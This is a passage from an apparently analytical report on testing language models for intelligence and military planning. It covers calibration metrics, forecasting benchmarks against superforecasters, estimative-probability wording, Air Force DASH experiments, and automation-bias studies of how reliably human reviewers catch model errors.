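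Aguilar (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as a Bridge Between Cyber Threats and Business Risk*, has an AI grader and an independent human analyst score the same outputs on the same rubric. This is a sensible safeguard, and an agency could apply it to a sample of reports and look closely at those where the two graders disagree. The AI grader should come from a different developer than the model that wrote the reports, since models from the same family may well share blind spots.

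A grader that sees only the draft will miss the invented officer, just as a human reader would. Giving it access to the files makes it far more useful. Ordinary software can check that every cited report exists, and a language model can then compare each claim with the passage it cites and flag the doubtful ones for a person to review. Analysts could then spend their time on cases like Curveball's, where the document is real but the source is lying.

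### Why the rubric can cross the classification barrier

The assessment about the missiles could never leave a classified network, but the standards are public. A developer can use them to grade its model on invented cases and an operator can use them on real ones, with both scoring the same nine criteria from 0 to 3. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) adapted the standards, along with a Homeland Security form for grading human analysts, to rate AI systems. In its sample evaluation, a summarising system gives the number of reports it drew on and links to them.

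Scores are also easier to release than reports. If the officials who review such releases agreed, an operator might tell a developer that 60 summaries averaged 0.9 for sources and 2.6 for argument. The developer would learn which skill needs work but not what went wrong, because a low score for sources could mean that the model invents reports or merely leaves out their dates. The raters' written comments would explain the score, but they quote the classified text. Raters could instead choose from a short list of standard fault labels, such as "cited report does not exist", so that the developer would know what to fix without learning what the classified text was about.

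## Testing whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Official graders judge an assessment's wording and don't score its accuracy, so it can earn top marks for expressing uncertainty even if every probability in it is far too high. To check the probabilities, testers have to collect many judgements, wait for the outcomes, and count how often the events given each probability happened. Intelligence agencies rarely do this, but language models give them a new reason to start and can supply many judgements to test.

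### Scoring a set of forecasts

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. If *f* is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and *N* is the number of forecasts, then:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (f − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Because the errors are squared, confident mistakes raise the score disproportionately. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 60% scores 0.36 and a forecast of 90% scores 0.81.

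*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration alone. The tester sorts the forecasts into groups of similar probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares each group's average forecast with the share of its events that happened. ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts *n* in each group:

ECE = Σ (n ÷ N) × |average forecast − share that happened|

Calibration differs from *discrimination*, which is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 100 border disputes break out and 50 lead to fighting. Three analysts forecast them all:

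| Analyst | Forecasts | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for every dispute | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 90% for 50 disputes, of which 45 lead to fighting; 10% for the rest, of which 5 do | 0 | 0.09 |
| C | The same split as B, but with 100% and 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Analyst A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a commander decide where to send troops. Analyst C distinguishes the dangerous disputes from the others as well as B does but is overconfident. C's fault is much easier to fix than A's, because a reader who knows about it can read 100% as 90%, while no adjustment to A's forecasts will reveal which disputes are dangerous.

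Both scores need many forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three models on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Claude's calibration curve had an odd spike between 50% and 60%, but only three questions fell in that range, and all three happened to resolve as yes.

### The seven official terms

Analysts mostly express probability in words, so a tester has to convert the words into numbers. ODNI's Directive 203 makes this easier by giving a percentage range for each of seven terms and their synonyms. The right-hand column below shows the median probabilities that ordinary people assigned to the same or similar words in a 2015 survey. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces these medians.

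| Official terms | Official range | Median reading |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | 2% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | 5% ("highly unlikely") |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | 20%; 10% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | 50% ("about even") |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | 70% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | 90% ("highly likely") |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | 95% |

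The official ranges match common usage well for high probabilities but poorly for low ones. An analyst who follows the directive can write "improbable" for something with a 40% chance, and a minister who reads the word in its everyday sense will take it to mean 10%.

Now suppose a model marks 100 judgements "very likely" and 70 prove true. The share is ten percentage points below even the bottom of the official range, and 17.5 points below its midpoint of 87.5%. If the tester enters each judgement at the midpoint, the Brier score is:

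0.70 × (0.875 − 1)² + 0.30 × (0.875 − 0)² ≈ 0.24

If the model had used "likely" to mean 70%, the score would have been 0.21. Relabelling can therefore lower the score by about 0.03. The remaining 0.21 comes from treating all 100 cases alike, and the model could reduce it only by distinguishing the 30 cases that were different from the other 70.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for this result. If events the model called "very likely" happened 80% of the time, 70 or fewer out of 100 would come true in only about 1% of tests. With only 20 judgements, 14 or fewer would come true in about 20% of tests, so the same 70% would be very weak evidence. Testing seven terms with several dozen judgements each already requires several hundred cases with known outcomes.

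A tester also has to distinguish *likelihood* from *confidence*. In the directive, likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence reflects the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. An analyst with excellent sources may be highly confident that a coup has an even chance of happening. ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them. Both calibration scores use likelihood, so a tester can't score an answer that says only "we have high confidence that the brigade will move". Human analysts have also left confidence language unexplained, and the National Intelligence University lists the flawed 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons among the examples.

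### How well human analysts do

The best human baseline comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored 1,514 forecasts made between March 2005 and December 2011. The forecasts came from 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as 9/10, and two experts from outside the unit later determined what had happened.

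The analysts did very well. They put 94% of the forecasts on the correct side of 50%, and their Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes split that score into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error
0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

A forecaster who gave the overall frequency of events every time would get a score equal to the variance. Discrimination lowered that score by about three-quarters, and poor calibration raised it very little. The calibration term squares the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so it differs from ECE. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

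When the analysts erred, they were too cautious, especially on hard or important questions. When Mandel and Barnes treated forecasts of 75% as 90% and forecasts of 90% as certain, with similar changes at the low end, the typical gap between forecast and observed frequency fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They warn other agencies against copying this correction before studying their own forecasts. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), found the same good calibration and the same caution in 2,013 forecasts that expressed probabilities in words.

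These results are encouraging, but 0.074 is not a suitable pass mark for a language model. The analysts chose what to forecast, and managers reviewed their numbers. One published example gives a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The score also excludes about one in five of the forecasts with numerical probabilities because their outcomes were too ambiguous, although counting those as partly right moved it only to 0.090. A fair comparison would require a model to answer the same questions on the same dates with the same evidence.

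### Why old questions give misleading scores

An agency with an archive like Canada's could test a model on it in an afternoon. But a model trained on text from 2025 has seen accounts of what happened in Egypt in 2011, so a good forecast of those events may only be recall. A search tool can also leak the outcome by returning an article from the following week.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that telling a model to "pretend not to know" an outcome doesn't reliably stop it from using that knowledge. The paper instead tests models on a conflict that began after their training data ended. This works well for a while, but the next generation of models will have the conflict in its training data.

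ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, tests models on questions about the future. It collects new questions every night and scores the forecasts as outcomes become known. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that this leaves no risk that a model's training data contained the answers. But a new system takes 50 days to reach the main leaderboard, and the Defense Department wants to field new models within 30 days of release. A provisional ranking appears after about ten days, but it covers only questions that software generates from databases. An agency that wants to know how a model does on six-month forecasts may have replaced the model twice before the outcomes are known.

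### Models against crowds and experts

In mid-2025, language models forecast more accurately than ordinary crowds but less accurately than experts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives OpenAI's o3 a Brier score of 0.135, against 0.149 for a crowd and 0.121 for experts. The expert figure comes from earlier papers, so the 0.014 gap between o3 and the experts is only a rough guide. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model on ForecastBench, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and trailed the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments.

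The gap then closed quickly. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. For a yes-or-no question that resolves as yes, the bots' score is:

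100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

Negative scores therefore favour the people. The summer result comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
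| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots would score −20 if they gave a 65% chance to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 80%. A score of −0.26 would mean the bots gave it 79.8%. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots did far worse than the ten best. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems.

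Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but two of its objections are strong. The first is that the human baseline dates from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The institute accepts that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The second is that ForecastBench shows entrants the current betting price on some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined this across more forecasters. ForecastBench had evaluated 527 by 11 August, and none, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the market price they were given. The superforecasters' median forecast was one of the two that came closest.

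The Metaculus results are less open to these objections because the professionals were live competitors and their forecasts were hidden. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on short-term public questions. The copying problem matters more for intelligence work than the exact ranking, because no betting market offers a price on whether a particular brigade will leave its depot. The leading systems also depend on live news. Cassi's software breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current reporting, and combines forecasts from several models. On an air-gapped network, an analyst's system can't reach most of that reporting unless someone transfers it in, and the system may be a single general-purpose model.

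### Accurate forecasters with poor calibration

A model can rank events well by likelihood and still assign them the wrong probabilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 69% of its answers correct and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12, meaning that its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points. GPT-5.2 at its longest reasoning setting had similar accuracy but an ECE of 0.395. Both models are now about a year old.

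The study concluded that more reasoning hurts calibration, but Metaculus found that it improves overall forecasting skill. In each of eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much they reasoned, the one that reasoned more scored better. Those bots read news summaries and combined five forecasts per question, which probably moderates extreme answers. An operator can't assume either result will apply, so it has to test the reasoning setting it intends to use.

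Errors also vary across the probability scale. In the 2025 comparison with experts, models were fairly well calibrated for events they gave less than a 10% chance. GPT-4.1 stayed fairly well calibrated up to about 70%, then became badly overconfident. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that when any of its three models gave an event about a 50% chance, it usually happened less than half the time. A single ECE figure would hide both patterns. Commanders act mostly on high forecasts, so the tester should report the calibration of those forecasts separately.

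The format of the request also affects forecasts. When the 2025 researchers asked for the forecast as part of a story, accuracy fell, and two Claude Sonnet models gave a probability of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. Intelligence assessments are also written in prose, though not as fiction, while nearly every forecasting benchmark asks for a bare number. A model that is well calibrated on those benchmarks may be less so when it drafts an assessment.

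### What models mean by "likely"

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rate 11 expressions of likelihood from 0 to 100, ten times each. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The worst mismatch was "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and read "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. This makes it a poor choice for any assessment, and the directive's list leaves it out.

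Most models also assign higher probabilities to "unlikely" and "improbable" than people do. This is a fault for most uses, but the directive also sets these words higher than the public does, so a model that reads "improbable" as 20% is closer to the directive than one that reads it as the public does. This could cause trouble if the model summarises a newspaper and a finished intelligence report together, because the same word means different things in each.

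Petridis and colleagues then checked whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a matching phrase, and in a separate query asked what number the phrase meant. Most models returned a number close to the original, but a few did no better than chance. An operator could run this test in an hour without classified material, and could ask the model to choose its phrases from the directive's seven terms.

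Interpreting an expression of uncertainty correctly is easier than using one when it is warranted. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 add expressions of uncertainty to their answers on mathematics, science and medicine. They converted the expressions to numbers using human ratings and checked whether the less certain answers were more often wrong. The wording predicted errors better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and subject. It did worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics, where a reader who relied on the model's hedges would have been misled.

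The researchers address this with VOCAL, a method that sets the number for each expression of confidence according to how often answers using it turn out to be correct. An agency could do the same with its own records. If a model's "very likely" proves true 70% of the time, software can print "likely" instead. But the agency needs a new table of these conversions for every new model, and the table can't improve discrimination.

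Some methods measure confidence without relying on the model's wording. A tester can ask the same question ten times and count how many answers agree in meaning, or use the probabilities the model assigns internally to each word it writes. Petridis and colleagues cite a review that found these internal probabilities more reliable than the confidence a model expresses. Repetition works with any model, but it takes more computing time and misses errors the model makes every time. Internal probabilities are available only if the deployed software exposes them.

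Confident wording is a less reliable sign of accuracy in some languages than in others. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong in English, compared with 18% in Mandarin. For Llama-3.1 8B, the smallest model tested, 49% of such answers were wrong across languages. Newer models surely make fewer mistakes, but a unit that works on foreign-language intercepts should still measure calibration in those languages, not just in English.

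### Declining to answer

Sometimes the correct response is that the file doesn't contain the answer. HalluLens, a benchmark from April 2025, tests for this by asking about invented things, such as animals, medicines and companies, and counting how often a model describes them as if they were real. Few operators would now deploy the models it first tested, so its method is more useful to them than its scores.

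Ordinary accuracy scores discourage a model from admitting ignorance, because a guess is sometimes right and "I don't know" never is. A tester can change this by deducting points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and declining earns 0, a model that is right with probability *p* should answer only when:

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of 9, it should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. A team that uses summaries to sort its reading might set the penalty at 1, while a team that checks whether a building is on the protected list would want a much higher one. The tester should also count unnecessary refusals, since a model that always declines never loses a point.

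To test this on intelligence questions, an analyst could take a file that supports an answer, delete the one report that settles it, and ask the model again. A good model would lower its probability or state what is missing. When the WARBENCH planning test removed information in a similar way, models did not consistently become more cautious. Human analysts hedge more than the directive calls for. In the Canadian study, about 16% of the forecasts could not be given a numerical probability because they used words as vague as "could" or "might".

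### Why calibration may fail on classified questions

Suppose a model passes all these tests on public questions. Its probabilities could still be badly wrong on a classified network, partly because of *base rates*, meaning how often the events in question happen at all. In the spring Metaculus tournament, a third of the yes-or-no questions resolved as yes. An office that watches for surprise attacks may see one in fifty of its suspected cases come true. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

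odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

If a third of events happen, the odds beforehand are 1 to 2. Evidence eight times as likely to appear before a real attack as before a false alarm raises those odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If only one event in fifty happens, the same evidence raises the odds from 1 to 49 to 8 to 49, a probability of 14%. A model that still assumed the one-in-three rate from the public questions would give an 80% chance of attack when the true figure was 14%.

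Secret evidence adds to the difficulty because a model's training data includes a great deal about how far to trust newspapers but very little about how often a particular kind of intercept turns out to be wrong. Intelligence also arrives piecemeal over days or weeks, and *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cites research in which models revised their forecasts too little and inconsistently as new evidence came in.

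Deception invalidates this arithmetic. An army that plans an attack will try to make its preparations look like an exercise, whereas nobody tries to fool forecasters about how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The army may plant the very signs that an analyst or a model has learned to trust. Evidence that was eight times as likely before a real attack as otherwise may then be worthless, or even suggest the wrong conclusion. Calibration tests that use only honest sources don't reveal this problem.

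*Unresolved outcomes* make the problem hard to detect. Some questions have no answer at the time, even in the other side's files. Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis, observed in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chance of an attack on Yugoslavia may have been unknowable because the Soviets had not yet made a binding decision, though he still thought analysts had a duty to estimate it. Other answers exist but are never discovered. Resolved cases also aren't a random sample. The model will seem worse than it is if investigators look hardest at strikes that killed civilians, and better than it is if staff record every building they hit as a confirmed target.

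Finally, a forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose a model issues ten warnings of attack at 80% each, and eight attacks would follow if the government did nothing. The government reinforces the border, which deters four of them. Only four attacks then follow the ten warnings, so a calibrated model appears overconfident by 40 percentage points. If an agency adjusted the model to match this result, its future warnings would understate the risk of attack in the absence of a response.

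Testers can partly avoid this by asking for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of attack if the border force stays as it is, and scoring only the cases where the condition held. Mandel and Barnes found that 15% of the judgements in the Canadian reports were conditional, and left them out of the scoring. Models also have less of a track record on conditional questions. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that models were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Its experts expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

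The institute is also using Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building and defending a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play on from there many times to see what would have happened otherwise. An intelligence agency can't replay a real border crisis, but it could use the same method in a simulated one to check whether events that a model gives an 80% probability still happen about 80% of the time when nobody acts on the warning.

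## Experiments with people who use the model's advice

A well-calibrated model can still contribute to a bad decision if the officer reading its advice trusts it at the wrong moments. The Defense Department's test guidance therefore has a category for the people who use a system. *Testing the Limits*, by Shoker and Dorsey, proposes testing the model together with its data, interface, operators, command structure and pace of work, because a model that passes a static benchmark may do much worse when staff have only seconds to judge each output.

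### What to measure

A tester needs to know how accurate people are alone, how accurate the model is alone, and how accurate people are with the model's advice. The tester also counts two kinds of mistake. *Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it, and it shows up as wrong advice that people accept. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, and it shows up as right advice that people reject. For yes-or-no questions, these figures are linked:

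team accuracy = m × (1 − r) + (1 − m) × (1 − a)

Here *m* is the model's accuracy, *r* is the share of its correct advice that people reject, and *a* is the share of its wrong advice that they accept.

Suppose officers alone correctly classify 80% of buildings and the model correctly classifies 90%. With the model's help, the officers reject 5% of its right answers and accept 60% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40, or 89.5%, which is much better than they did alone but slightly worse than the model. Because the model is right nine times as often as it is wrong, rejecting 5% of its right answers lowers accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, while correcting 40% of its wrong answers raises it by only 4.

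Those officers may still be worth having, because the formula gives bombing a clinic and sparing a depot equal weight, although bombing a clinic is far worse. Testers should therefore report *a* and *r* separately and say which mistakes could have led to a strike.

The last measure is time, which means little on its own. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Defense Department report that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise. That figure doesn't show whether the staff missed more mistakes.

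### Friendly or enemy aircraft

The largest experiment on national security tasks is an earlier one that did not use a language model. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from features such as wing shape whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants practised on five aircraft without a time limit, then had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten more, some with features partly or wholly hidden.

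After most answers, a supposed teammate gave a recommendation, and participants could keep their answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was right. Participants switched 23% of the time.

How often people switched their answers after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, the probability of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They think a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But these figures include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they measure reliance on AI more than bias.

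The participants were also bad at the task, so they had good reason to take advice. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

People switched more often when they heard that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training". The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so this description didn't indicate whether the advice was accurate. An operator who tells staff that a model has passed its tests may likewise lead them to check it less, even if the tests were poor.

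### The same test at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 US Military Academy cadets who took the test with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The study used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| How often people switched to wrong AI advice | Public | Cadets |
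|---|---|---|
| As a share of all trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of trials where the AI was wrong, adjusted for other differences | 18.2% | 8.3% |

In both rows, the cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the public, but the choice of denominator doubles the rate. Even the second row includes people who had nothing to switch because their first answer was already wrong and matched the advice. If first answers were as accurate as in practice (52% for the public and 77% for the cadets), the public gave up correct first answers roughly 35% of the time and the cadets roughly 11%. Many of the public's correct answers were probably lucky guesses, though, and abandoning a guess shows little bias.

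Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training caused the difference between the cadets and the public, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets answered in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets were also better at the task, although the adjusted figures account for practice scores.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that the cadets were no less averse to algorithms than the other group. The 45% figure is hard to trust because the AI gave correct advice in only about half the trials, so participants would have had to reject that advice about nine times in ten. The paper counts people as following advice only if they switched to it, so the 45% seems to include people who had agreed with the AI from the start.

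People can also cause deaths by rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after overriding a combat system that had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

Neither study could measure *errors of omission*, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alarm. This gap is more serious for language models, because when a summary leaves out a warning, the reader has no bad advice to reject.

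### Air Force planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested software with working military staff. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) gives company programmers about two weeks to build planning tools, which officers then try in simulated battles in Las Vegas. ExecutiveGov reports that in the first sprint, battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes. This is a sensible way to compare how people perform with and without the prototypes, though they may do better the second time because of practice.

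| Experiment | Speed, according to officials | Quality, according to officials |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, spring 2025 | About seven times faster | Machine errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | 10 plans in 8 seconds; people took 16 minutes for 3 | "On par" with people, but some plans not viable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Up to 90% faster than people, who took about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of people's |
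| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six taskings in the time of one | No figures |
| DASH, July 2026 | "Significantly" faster | No figures |

Officials gave different accounts of DASH-2, an experiment in which software matched weapons to targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) called the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Days later, Major General Robert Claude, who helped run the programme, told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He described subtle mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day.

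Both accounts can be true if the human plans were also flawed. The Department also said that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so about 30% of the recommendations from at least one tool were invalid. Claude's account is more useful to an officer because it describes the kind of mistake to look for.

DASH-3 produced the most striking comparison, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their usual training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. They also gave staff unclassified approximations of the classified performance data they normally use. People and machines got the same 20 or so pages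 of briefing, but the company behind the best tool had reworked it all into a form its software could process. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The 97% is also the score of the best tool, and picking the top scorer after the event tends to overstate how good it is. The score also doesn't show that the fault from DASH-2 was gone. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the simulation did not fully include weather, and staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand, so a tool that ignored clouds might not have lost marks for it.

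The 2026 experiments tested more complicated arrangements but have produced less public evidence on quality. In May, the Air Force linked three tools from different teams. One identified possible threats, one matched them with weapons and other capabilities, and one wrote plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying analysis was still under way. If each tool were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 91% of the time.

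Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the July sprint collected data on workload and on how staff carried out each step. The sprint again took place in an unclassified environment, according to a photograph caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*.

The public figures mostly compare people with machines. They don't include the share of bad machine plans that officers caught, though the Air Force may have that information. Officials reported that officers came to trust the tools more during DASH-3, which is good only if the tools they came to trust were reliable. Officials haven't said which tools used language models, but some probably did, since Ohlund reported no hallucinations but warned that language models might have trouble with military jargon.

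### Professional analysts and generative AI

The results so far don't include a controlled comparison of intelligence analysts working with and without a language model. Some evidence comes from finance, where analysts also turn many documents into forecasts. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that analysts' forecasts became less accurate in reports written with AI assistance. When the researchers had a machine-learning model make the forecasts instead, its accuracy didn't fall significantly. They concluded that the information was still good but that the analysts were processing it badly or not at all.

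This was a study of analysts' ordinary work, not a randomised experiment, so other differences between the analysts may have affected the result. Financial analysts also learn within months whether a forecast was right. Intelligence analysts often don't, so they have less chance to discover that a tool is making their work worse.

User surveys can't fill this gap, because an officer can have an excellent experience with a tool that has just misled him. Testers should still record people's experience of using a model as well as the accuracy of its output, as *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) argues.

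### How an error gets past a reviewer

Suppose a model recommends a building as a target and cites two intercepted calls as evidence that an enemy commander is there. The first call supports this, but the model has misread the second, in which the commander says he has moved out.

The recommendation is *fluent*, with the dates, report numbers and clear conclusion that a correct one would have. The officer has *little time*, with 40 recommendations to review in a four-hour shift, or six minutes for each. The *source is out of view*, since the screen shows only report numbers, and finding and reading both intercepts in another program takes ten minutes. The model has a *good record*, since the last 50 recommendations the officer checked were all correct.

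A run of correct answers is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A model that is wrong 2% of the time will still give 50 correct answers in a row 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). An officer who checked every answer would spend more than eight hours for each error found. Because skipping any one check is reasonable, the officer misses the error.

Research on other kinds of automation supports the last step. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Testers therefore can't assume that reviewers will catch the same share of a model's mistakes after it improves, although the team may still make fewer mistakes overall.

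An experiment could separate the four causes by giving officers invented files, planting known errors in the recommendations, and changing one thing at a time:

| Factor | Harder to catch the error | Easier to catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | One polished paragraph | Separate claims, with gaps marked |
| Time | Two minutes | Ten minutes |
| Source | Report number only | Original passage beside each claim |
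| Record | First 30 recommendations all right | Six of the first 30 wrong |

Using every combination gives 16 versions. Testing them all takes fewer answers than it might seem, because each answer provides evidence about all four factors. Suppose testers want to detect a fall from 40% to 20% in the share of wrong recommendations that officers accept. By the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% significance level), they need about 80 wrong recommendations under each setting of a factor, or 160 in all. Forty officers would be enough if each saw four. In practice the testers would need more, since one officer's answers tend to resemble each other. The record also has to vary between officers, because officers can't forget the mistakes they have already seen.

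The error rate is harder to set. If a model is wrong once in 50 times, an officer has to review about 200 recommendations to see four errors. Testers could save time by making one in five recommendations wrong, but officers who keep finding mistakes will look harder, so the experiment will overstate how vigilant they are at work. The test also has to include correct recommendations, or an officer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

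### Does a human reviewer make the system safe?

Claude answered the doubts about DASH-2 by saying that a human would have to stay in the loop to make sure the plans were viable. This is reassuring only if the human can check them. Two companies' tools in that experiment each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute each, checking 6,000 would take 100 hours. Staff would have to look at a few from the top of the list, so the software's ordering would determine which ones they reviewed.

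DASH-3 gives another reason for doubt, because fewer than half the plans that people wrote under pressure were viable. Spotting a bad plan is usually easier than writing a good one, but noticing that an infrared sensor can't see through cloud takes the same knowledge as choosing a better weapon. An officer too rushed to use that knowledge when planning will probably be too rushed to use it when reviewing. Press accounts of real campaigns describe reviews that lasted only seconds.

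Supporters of human review can reply that organisations can give reviewers better training and tools. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training but don't isolate its effect. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend teaching operators and commanders how these systems fail, and having operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. They also warn that people who repeatedly defer to a machine may lose the skill to do the assessment themselves, so one course at the start won't be enough. At ten minutes each, careful review of the 40 recommendations in the example would take nearly seven hours, and the shift lasts four. The unit would have to add reviewers or consider fewer targets.

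Showing the source would probably help more than asking the model to explain its answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encouraged people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. A language model can write a persuasive explanation for its misreading of an intercept, but an officer who sees the words "we have moved out" beside the claim has a fair chance of catching the error.

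A required second review helps if it is independent. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 16% of errors will get past both. If they read the same paragraph and the second can see that the first approved it, they will tend to miss the same errors, and close to 40% could still get past both.

Officers could also record their own judgement before they see the model's. Participants in both aircraft experiments did this, so the experiments may have found less automation bias than staff would show if they saw the machine's answer first. Recording a judgement first loses most of the time the model would save, so a unit might reserve this step for targets near civilians.

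Even with these remedies, a unit can't assume that review works. It can test this by planting 50 errors in a training exercise and counting how many its officers catch. Human review is a serious safeguard if they catch 45, but if they catch only 10, the unit is relying mainly on the model.

### Students, civilians and unclassified scenarios

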